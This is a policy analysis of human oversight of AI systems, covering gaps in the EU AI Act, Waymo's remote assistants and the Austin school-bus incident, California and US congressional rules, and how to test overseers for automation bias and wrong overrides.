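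Some systems fall outside these duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision) count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that manages a shop's stock might therefore need no appointed overseer. Article 2 also leaves AI safety components in motor vehicles mainly to vehicle legislation, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the people who assist driverless cars.

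Medical AI could also face different rules. A new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including those in Article 14, where a product law such as the one on medical devices already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit.

### What the Act leaves out

A remote radiologist faces several separate checks before and after reading a scan. Few of them have an equivalent for AI overseers.

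| Check on a remote radiologist | Equivalent for an AI overseer under the Act |
|---|---|
| Licence from a government | None |
| Specialist examination or certificate | None |
| Public register of qualified people | None; the EU's database lists AI systems |
| Credentialing by the hospital | The deployer must choose competent people but can decide how |
| Privileges for named kinds of work | None, though "necessary" competence should depend on the task |
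| Comparison with a second reader | Only for remote biometric identification, before the deployer acts |
| Location requirement, as for Medicare's final reads | None |

Other laws can fill some of these gaps. A radiologist who oversees scan-reading AI must still meet whatever medical licensing rules apply, because Article 26 leaves the deployer's other legal duties in place. People who oversee credit-scoring systems usually don't belong to a licensed profession.

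European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight that could add detail. The German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was published as a draft on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. According to DIN's summary, it provides terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector and is primarily intended for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The summary mentions no examination, certificate, register or location requirement for overseers. A standard aimed mainly at these organisations seems unlikely to set a professional qualification, though the final version could still change.

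There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because overseers of insulin pumps and of hiring software need different knowledge, and a single European examination would probably test neither well. Bundesnetzagentur likewise argues that no single approach to AI literacy fits every organisation. But medicine has the same problem and deals with it through specialties and privileges. The difficulty of writing one test for everybody is a better reason to write several than to have none.

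### Can anyone check compliance?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a deployer's oversight meets the Act's requirements. An auditor can use a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer has received training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override the right ones.

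A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can complete it without having effective oversight. It is also hard to know where the list should end, since the auditor could ask about particular skills or the maximum length of a shift. Practical tests measure what people do, but they cost much more and require specialists in experimental research. Their results may not apply well to a different workplace, and an organisation might have to repeat the tests whenever the software or the staff changed.

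Both methods work less well where experts disagree about the right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system cannot always satisfy all of them. Before testing whether the Lisbon overseers catch unfair refusals, a tester must decide which refusals are unfair. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a deployer could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

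They suggest combining the methods, with a practical test if the checklist gives unclear results. This would miss some of the worst cases, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. The Radiology Group would have done well on most checklists, because its American radiologists could correct every draft, yet one of them was rubber-stamping reports. It would be safer to test some deployers at random, along with those whose systems could do the most harm.

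Gaube and colleagues offer a more detailed template. For each group of overseers, an organisation writes down their knowledge and skills, their authority (such as the power to halt the system), their duties and the goals that guide them. The framework behind it turns competence into questions that someone could investigate:

- Do the overseers get the right information, early enough to use it?
- Can they notice the signs of a problem?
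- Do they interpret those signs correctly?
- Do they have the skill, permission and willingness to act?
- Is there an intervention that would work in the time available?

These questions are more useful than the word "competence" because they distinguish a poor overseer from a good one who has been given an impossible job. Further training won't help the Lisbon staff if they see only a score and not the applicant's file. It also won't help much if their employer rewards them for accepting the AI's decisions quickly, which Gaube and colleagues identify as a common way for organisations to undermine oversight.

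But the template doesn't set a minimum level of competence. Each organisation describes the abilities its overseers need, so a careless one can describe modest abilities. Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities. They did not measure whether overseers caught more errors after it was used.

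Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, is more pessimistic about paperwork. He argues that the Act requires overseers to be able to overturn a bad output, but outsiders can see only procedure, such as an appointment or a training course. He calls procedure a poor proxy for this ability and cites an experiment on automation bias. The ability also tends to fade when the AI is good, because the overseer has little to correct.

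This argument is persuasive about records of appointments and training, but less so about some other kinds of record. The time a radiologist spent on a scan is also procedural evidence, and it was enough to expose The Radiology Group. The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, lists "forced error" as a way to keep overseers aware, presumably by showing them deliberate mistakes. This may come closer to a test of ability.

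Bauer's own solution is a promise of money. The company that supplies the oversight would agree to pay the client if it fails, and a company with poor overseers couldn't afford to make the same promise. The payment must exceed the loss, because clients can't prove every failure. If *v* is the client's loss and *θ* is the chance that a failure comes to light and can be proved, the promised payment *L* must satisfy:

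*L* ≥ *v* ÷ *θ*

If the Austrian lender could prove 60 per cent of the Lisbon company's failures, the company would have to promise to pay about 1.7 times the loss from each proven failure for the lender to break even on average. The figure rises if the lender checks the work with software built on the same AI model as the system under review, since the two may miss the same errors and the lender would then find fewer failures.

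Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise if they regard the amount beyond the loss as a penalty. In Bauer's model, Austrian and American courts limit the payment to compensation for the loss, so the promise would not work for the Austrian lender. English courts may allow more, but he knows of no court that has done so because the money helps maintain human ability. His model is theoretical, and he runs a compliance advisory firm that may benefit if companies see the problem as serious. Still, he is probably right that until late 2027 contracts will do more than regulators to determine whether oversight is real.

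### Two more specific rules

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires more openness about human overseers. Many content moderators oversee AI in practice, because software flags a post and a person decides what to do about it. Article 42 requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also report the moderators' qualifications and language skills, and the training and support they receive.

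This is still only a reporting duty and sets no minimum standard, so a platform that disclosed having two moderators who read Maltese would comply with it. But the figures let outsiders notice the shortage, and a regulator can ask how two people cope. The AI Act has no equivalent, so an Austrian borrower cannot look up who oversees the lender's system or what they know about credit.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy, broken down by language. The public can therefore learn how often the software is wrong and what qualifications the moderators have, but not how often the moderators correct its errors.

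Utah has been more precise about the amount of checking. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

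The physician starts as what Baum and Laux call a gate, able to block a decision before it takes effect. After the 100th patient, the review becomes asynchronous. It can improve later decisions but comes too late to block the one under review, so a patient may already have used the cream. This delay is tolerable for acne treatments, which rarely do serious harm, but would be much less so for chemotherapy.

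Checking the first 100 patients can catch an AI that is often wrong, but a clean record over so few is weak evidence that it is safe to loosen the checks. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1 per cent of cases, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 100, even with a physician who never missed one. Over 500 patients, the physicians would expect to see about five.

The physicians presumably need a Utah licence because their patients are there. That requirement comes from the state's general medical law, not the schedule of reviews, and Utah could relax it for a pilot. If it hasn't, the person overseeing an acne prescription in Utah will be better certified than the AI Act requires of someone overseeing a loan decision in Vienna.

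## How do regulators treat people abroad who assist driverless cars?

American lawmakers have not settled whether someone in another country may assist a driverless car. California allows it if the person has the right training and a driving licence, which can be foreign. A bill in the House of Representatives would forbid people abroad from assisting driverless trucks, but the full House has not voted on it. Much of the argument concerns Waymo, which has about half of its remote assistants in the Philippines, although the assistant responsible for its best-documented mistake was in Michigan.

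### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey traces the controversy to a Senate hearing in February 2026, "Hit the Road, Mac". Waymo, represented by its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed there that it had staff in the Philippines. Markey sent questions to Waymo and six other companies the same month.

Ryan McNamara's reply for Waymo (2026) gives the most detail about the overseas work. McNamara, the company's head of operations, wrote that it had more than 3,000 cars in six American cities and provided over 400,000 paid trips a week. About 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. A typical request works as follows:

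1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do so even when it is confident enough to proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of request.
3. The assistant answers. The task might be to check whether the car is clean or to suggest a path around an obstacle.
4. The software uses the answer or rejects it, and the assistant becomes available to other cars.

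Each request usually takes a few seconds. According to McNamara, the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers. The assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so they have less power than the person Baum and Laux call a "switch", who can step in without being asked. If the software makes an error with high confidence, the car may never send them a request.

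All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help, but Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes for each of 400,000 trips, even if the assistants are never idle. That is too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars. But a trip might need only five seconds of help at a dangerous moment, and an average wouldn't show how often that happens. Waymo also kept its ratio of assistants to cars confidential, though its other figures work out to about one assistant for every 43 cars if the whole fleet is in use.

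Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must have a Philippine driving licence, upper-intermediate English and a clean driving record, and must pass drug tests. They work through contractors under Waymo's supervision and learn local road rules. All assistants, wherever they work, take a test for each type of request before handling live ones, and recertify every six months. The certificates resemble hospital privileges, but an assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain, whereas few hospitals would suspend a radiologist over a single misread scan.

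Waymo leaves crashes, dealings with the police and other complicated emergencies to its most experienced assistants, who all work in the United States. In 2025 it had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one centre and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry group's best practice. The audit seems closer to the checklist that Langer and colleagues describe than to a practical test of oversight. McNamara gave no figures for how often assistants answer wrongly.

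### What Markey objects to

Markey's office argues that using assistants abroad increases delays, lets people without American driving licences influence traffic, and creates security risks.

The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant. Waymo reported a median of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres a second, so during the extra 100 milliseconds it covers:

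13.4 × 0.1 = 1.34 metres

The car therefore travels about 1.3 metres farther before an assistant in the Philippines sees its position than it would if the assistant were in Arizona. If the answer takes equally long to return, the extra distance doubles to about 2.7 metres.

| Company | Reported one-way delay | Distance covered at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 1.3–1.9 m; worst case 6.7 m |
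| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | 4.0 m and 1.1 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures | |

A few metres could matter a great deal to someone steering or braking a car remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An assistant usually spends much longer thinking than the signal is delayed. If an assistant takes five seconds to answer, a car at 30 mph could travel 67 metres, and the extra 2.7 metres from a 200-millisecond delay would make little difference. The software must in any case check whether the answer still makes sense when it arrives.

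McNamara argued that network quality matters more than distance, because Waymo's two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the delay from overseas is still two-thirds longer than from the American centres. But Motional's signals take longer to reach its assistants in the United States than Waymo's take to reach the Philippines. Delay matters less for Motional because its cars typically have a person on board. Even so, the comparison suggests that a limit on delay would work better than a limit on location if delay is the main concern.

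A better criticism is that Waymo reported only median delays, although Markey had also asked for the worst case. Half of Waymo's signals take longer than the median. May Mobility's worst-case delay was more than three times its usual delay.

Markey's office argues that a foreign driving licence can't replace an American one because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that its assistants never drive and receive training in the local rules. Markey is right that a Philippine licence is poor evidence that someone knows what Texas law requires near a school bus, but a Michigan licence isn't ideal evidence either, because traffic laws also differ between American states. Motional lets a few assistants work without a licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one, which seems reasonable for a job that involves no driving. A test on the traffic laws where the cars operate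 would be more relevant than a licence from anywhere else.

The security argument is that foreign laws may apply to the overseas centres in place of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. McNamara wrote that Waymo encrypts its communications, requires a physical security device to log in, and bans personal electronics from the operations floor. He added that the software can refuse unsafe guidance. That safeguard is limited, because an intruder who couldn't steer a car might still be able to give it a false answer, whether the centre was overseas or in America.

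### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant, who seems to have made an honest mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

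At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped, as Texas law requires. Three other vehicles drove past. The Waymo car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

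Markey's office used the incident to ask whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. The NTSB had already reported that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so a foreign licence is unlikely to have been the problem. Delay is also an unlikely explanation, because the car was standing still and the stop arms were out both before and after the assistant answered.

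Markey's office has a stronger argument about the software. Every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet the car in Austin stopped correctly and then broke the law by following a remote assistant's advice. The assurance is more plausible when the car has its own evidence for refusing, such as when it detects a cyclist in the path an assistant suggests. The Austin car asked about the bus because it was unsure what it was seeing, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

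The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the assistant said no. It is also investigating other cases in which Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that the school district had counted at least 19 violations. In December 2025, a month before the incident handled from Novi, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

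One mistake in Michigan doesn't show that the assistants in the Philippines are just as good. Waymo could check by comparing the two groups' error rates on the same types of request, much as Storjohann and colleagues compared remote and in-house reads by the same radiologists. It probably has most of the data, since it logs every interaction and already measures whether assistants' answers are correct. Without published results, neither Markey nor anyone else outside the company can establish whether the overseas staff are worse.

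### California accepts a foreign licence

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who steer or brake a vehicle in real time.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires remote assistants for test vehicles to hold a valid driving licence and complete training on the driving software, the tools and the procedure for escalating difficult cases. The manufacturer must also certify each assistant for each type of request. Assistants must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and must follow police instructions during a traffic stop.

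California's April 2026 autonomous vehicle regulations don't explicitly say whether a remote assistant's licence can be foreign. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the department confirmed to the committee that it can, so the work can take place outside the United States. California has therefore adopted a destination-country rule that accepts foreign evidence. Unlike the EU's rule for doctors, it doesn't depend on shared minimum standards.

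The rules don't fully compensate for this. The list of required training topics includes the company's technology and procedures but not California's traffic laws. Waymo teaches local road rules anyway, but another company could apparently meet the requirement without doing so.

California is much stricter about remote drivers than remote assistants. Remote drivers need a state permit, and must have held a driving licence for the previous three years with no more than one violation point. They are ineligible if they caused a crash that injured or killed someone, or if they had a drink- or drug-driving conviction in the previous ten years. Remote assistants need no state permit and don't have to meet these driving-history conditions. The distinction makes sense where the software can check the advice independently, but the assistant in Austin had almost as much influence over whether the car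 moved as a driver would have had.

It is also unclear how much the state knows about individual assistants. The California Assembly Transportation Committee says manufacturers must tell the department who their assistants are. The testing rules explicitly require this for remote drivers, but for assistants they require the manufacturer to keep records of names, licence numbers, where the licences were issued and which requests each person can handle. Those records would at least let an investigator trace a wrong answer to a named person.

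California controls the work mainly through the manufacturer. If something goes wrong, the state can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation without suspending its entire permit. Manufacturers must also tell the department their average and maximum delays and explain how they tested the system's ability to cope with them. California sets no limit on these delays, but the requirement covers the worst-case figure that Waymo left out of its reply to Markey.

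Having enough staff may matter more than where they work. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with someone who knows the vehicle's situation. Manufacturers must also explain how they decide how many assistants to have available. It is hard to tell from Waymo's average of 70 people on duty whether it could cope with hundreds of requests at once.

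### A House bill would keep the work in America

By contrast, the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill, requires remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers to work from inside the country or one of its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Like Medicare's rule for final reads, this requirement applies regardless of a person's qualifications.

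The bill wouldn't affect Waymo's robotaxi staff. *The BUILD America 250 Act*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the bill covers commercial vehicles, mainly those weighing at least 10,001 pounds, and excludes most robotaxis. Sidley still thinks the location requirement probably came from the concerns about robotaxis at the Senate hearing.

| | California's rules | BUILD America 250 bill |
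|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Driverless cars and many heavy trucks | Driverless commercial vehicles |
| Where assistants may work | Any country | United States and its territories |
| Driving licence | Any valid licence, including a foreign one | Licence to operate a commercial vehicle |
| Limits on assistants' hours | None in the testing rules | Federal limits for some assistants |
| Status | Adopted in April 2026 | Approved by a House committee |

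The House transport committee approved the bill by 62 to 2 on 22 May. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe this vote, but their title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, could be read as meaning that the full House passed the bill. *Graves, Bresnahan help advance bipartisan BUILD America 250 Act* (Office of Rep. Rob Bresnahan, 2026) gives the same committee vote.

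The bill then stalled. In July, the committee's chairman said it wouldn't reach the full House until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress later extended the existing transport programmes until 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). In November, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the bill and probably wouldn't before the new Congress in January. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, but Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee next year, wants to use this one as a starting point, so the location requirement could return.

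At least one trucking company, Aurora, already meets the location requirement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that all of Aurora's assistants work in Texas or Pennsylvania. The licensing requirement could be harder for Aurora to meet, because the company requires only an ordinary American driving licence, although some of its assistants used to drive commercially.

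Working hours could also be a problem. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, but federal rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period. Peters and colleagues say the bill would count time spent monitoring a driverless truck as driving time. An assistant with an hour of breaks might stay within the limit, but the company would have to track their hours. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, a trade article, reports that the bill would also require the transport department to set a maximum number of trucks per person.

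These limits address tiredness and overload more directly than a location requirement does. An assistant in Texas helping too many trucks is more worrying than one in the Philippines helping a manageable number. The location requirement also doesn't guarantee a short connection, because an assistant in Guam would qualify, and Guam is closer to Manila than to Hawaii.

Protecting American jobs is another possible reason for the requirement, but few jobs are at stake so far. Waymo has 70 assistants on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines. Covering those 35 positions around the clock takes about 150 full-time workers. Even if Congress extended the requirement to robotaxis, it would affect only a small part of Waymo's operation, though the number of jobs could grow with the fleet.

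As with Medicare's rule, the best argument for the requirement is that American investigators can more easily reach the assistant. The requirement matters less for compensation, because the bill would make the manufacturer responsible for the driver's duties when the software is driving. An injured person could usually pursue the company without first finding the assistant. Investigators could also get much of what they need from the company if it had to preserve the question, the images, the answer and the assistant's identity.

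The case for requiring workers to be in America is still stronger for some tasks than for others. In another case, in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Being in the country probably helps with calls to local emergency services, and Waymo already keeps its emergency team there. The case seems weaker for tasks such as checking whether a car's back seat is clean.

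## What should a test of AI oversight measure?

A test of AI oversight should measure whether the overseer gets better final results than accepting all of the AI's output would. This depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the overseer catches and how many of its correct outputs the overseer wrongly changes. Skill at the underlying task helps, but experiments suggest testing that skill is a poor substitute for testing oversight directly.

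### Are good radiologists good at catching an AI's mistakes?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

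| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. A test with only correct suggestions would therefore not have shown the large difference between them. Even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using software that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

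Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable both times. But each group made only 30 ratings of these scans with the AI, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

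A much larger analysis from 2024 gives less reason to rely on experience. Researchers examined how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit from the AI. Radiologists who read well alone still tended to read well with AI, but their accuracy without it was a poor predictor of whether it would help or harm their performance. The researchers suggested that hospitals might need to use a realistic simulation to measure how each radiologist responds to a particular AI system.

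Their analysis also gives test designers a reason to measure a radiologist's solo accuracy and the benefit from AI on separate X-rays. When the researchers used the same X-rays for both, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more from AI, but only because someone who does badly by chance will usually do better next time. The link disappeared when they used separate X-rays.

Outside medicine, Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. The correlation between solo skill and skill with AI was about 0.64, so differences in solo skill accounted for roughly 41 per cent (0.64 squared) of the differences in skill with AI. Allowing for uncertainty in the correlation, Riedl and Weidmann conclude that solo skill leaves at least 38 per cent of the differences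 in skill with AI unexplained.

These people could question the chatbot, and they improved even on questions it couldn't answer by itself. Riedl and Weidmann found a different pattern in older data on 1,621 people, some of whom had received fixed AI advice with an explanation. On every question where the advice was wrong, people who saw it did worse than people who worked alone. A radiologist who reviews a finished draft is in a similar position to the people who received fixed advice. A test should therefore use the same software as the job, since someone who catches mistakes by questioning an AI may not catch them in a draft.

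### Why false alarms are not enough

An AI that checks scans can mislead a radiologist by marking something harmless or by failing to mark something dangerous. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers interpreted 60 cases alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI.

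In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when they used AI. But in the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 39 per cent with AI, up from 21 per cent without it. If the test had contained only false alarms, the AI would have appeared to make these readers better.

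One healthy mammogram may help explain the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that six of the ten readers wrongly marked it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The AI had marked it three times, but with suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. The readers may have found these low scores reassuring.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested the effect of wrong advice more directly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). They altered 30 per cent of an AI's grades for 200 mammograms by one step, to make the mistakes plausible. Six radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1 per cent of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they wrongly changed a correct first answer in 33.9 per cent of cases. Forming an opinion first therefore seems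 to have given them little protection, although Pesapane recommends it in his list of skills for trainee radiologists.

Radiologists can also trust an AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of about 55,000 women, an AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6 per cent of the women whom only the AI had flagged, against 14.2 per cent of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. Someone who ignores all of an AI's alerts would pass a test that contained only false alarms, so a test should also include correct alerts.

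### When does an overseer make things worse?

Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 100 of 10,000 cases. An overseer catches 60 of them, which leaves 40. But the overseer also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct outputs, which adds 198 mistakes. The total rises from 100 to 238, so accepting every output would have been better.

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its mistakes that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. The overseer reduces the number of mistakes only if:

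*f* < *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

In this example, the limit is 0.6 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.6 per cent. An overseer who accepts 98 per cent of the correct outputs sounds competent, but wrongly overrides the other 2 per cent, which is more than three times the limit.

Experts can fail this test while appearing to pass a more familiar one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

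For a physician who would otherwise work alone, this is a clear improvement. But the counts in the study imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. If we treat them as CORA's overseers, they increased the number of wrong answers from 92 to 128. They might do better with real patients, whom they could examine and question.

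*EduPanel* (2026) gives comparable figures from another field. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

Rearranging the formula shows that an overseer reduces mistakes only when the AI's error rate is above *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*). The table applies this threshold to the three groups, counting each of the video experts' alarms as an override.

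| Who checks the AI | AI mistakes caught | Correct outputs rejected | AI error rate above which checking helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer in the example | 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Physicians using CORA | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Experts using EduPanel | 44% | 10% | 19% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because people may change how they check as an AI improves. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In the worked example, the overseer makes 3.3 wrong overrides for every mistake caught, so the checking is worthwhile if a missed mistake does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong override. That may well be true if the AI misses cancers and a wrong override means an unnecessary second scan. It is less obvious for a lender, where both kinds of mistake might mean refusing a good borrower. A tester should decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before anyone takes the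 test.

Escalation can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. If the same overseer sends every doubtful case to a senior colleague instead of overriding the AI, the colleague receives 258 cases, of which 60 are real mistakes and 198 are false alarms. If the colleague judges them all correctly, the total falls from 100 mistakes to 40, with 2.6 per cent of cases needing a second look. A test should therefore let people accept, override or escalate, and deduct marks for each escalation so that they can't pass by escalating everything.

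### What should the test contain?

The planted mistakes should resemble the AI's real mistakes and vary in type. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people and AI systems notice different things. In one task, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. In another, people spotted signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Someone who scores well at spotting obvious fraud may therefore be poor at overseeing an AI that writes software.

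Some of the AI's mistakes should also come with persuasive evidence. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer. When the physicians had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The physicians were checking the evidence, and it misled them. A test in which every wrong answer has weak support would give people who can be misled this way much too high a score.

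A test should score what overseers do as well as what they notice, because noticing an AI's error does not help the patient if the overseer still follows its advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, scored their classification of each breast image separately from their recommendation for the patient. Under this scoring, a trainee who classified an image correctly but followed the AI's wrong advice on treatment would still count as biased.

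Overseers must also recognise when a series of mistakes has a common cause. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs from those who redesign or retrain the system, and want the first group to report risks it can't deal with itself. A test could include the same unusual mistake in five cases spread over a day. An overseer who corrected all five but told nobody would have protected those five people, but the fault could still affect others.

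### How can a test measure attention when mistakes are rare?

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that missed cases increase as a disease becomes rarer. He said that about 0.4 per cent of North American women screened for breast cancer have it. A test with cancer at that rate would need thousands of images, so most tests use a much higher rate.

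Radiologists may behave differently when a test contains more cancers than they usually see. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read a list with many cancers detected 81 per cent of them, while the original readers had detected 61 per cent during ordinary screening. The radiologists in the study also raised more false alarms, probably in part because they expected to find cancer. A high score on such a test may therefore be a poor measure of how attentive someone is during routine work.

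PERFORMS, a scheme for breast-screening readers in the UK, has this limitation but is still a useful model. Readers interpret sets of difficult mammograms with confirmed outcomes and can compare their results with their colleagues'. Everyone sees the same cases, so the comparison is much fairer than one between radiologists with different patients. In England, readers who score better also tend to detect more cancers in routine screening, which is some evidence that the scores predict performance at work. But a tendency across hundreds of readers doesn't establish that a particular reader is safe.

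A version for AI oversight would give everyone the same cases and the same AI outputs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did this for office work. Participants all reviewed the same AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained deliberate mistakes, such as an incorrect step.

Airports test baggage screeners' attention while they work. Software inserts a fictional image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. The screener doesn't know when the next one will appear. The score directly measures performance at work, at least on threats like those in the images.

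An employer could do the same with an AI overseer who must approve each output. The software would occasionally insert a mistake and block it from taking effect if the overseer approved it. For overseers who step in only when something goes wrong, a realistic simulation would often be safer, because a fake emergency during live work could lead them to stop a real service.

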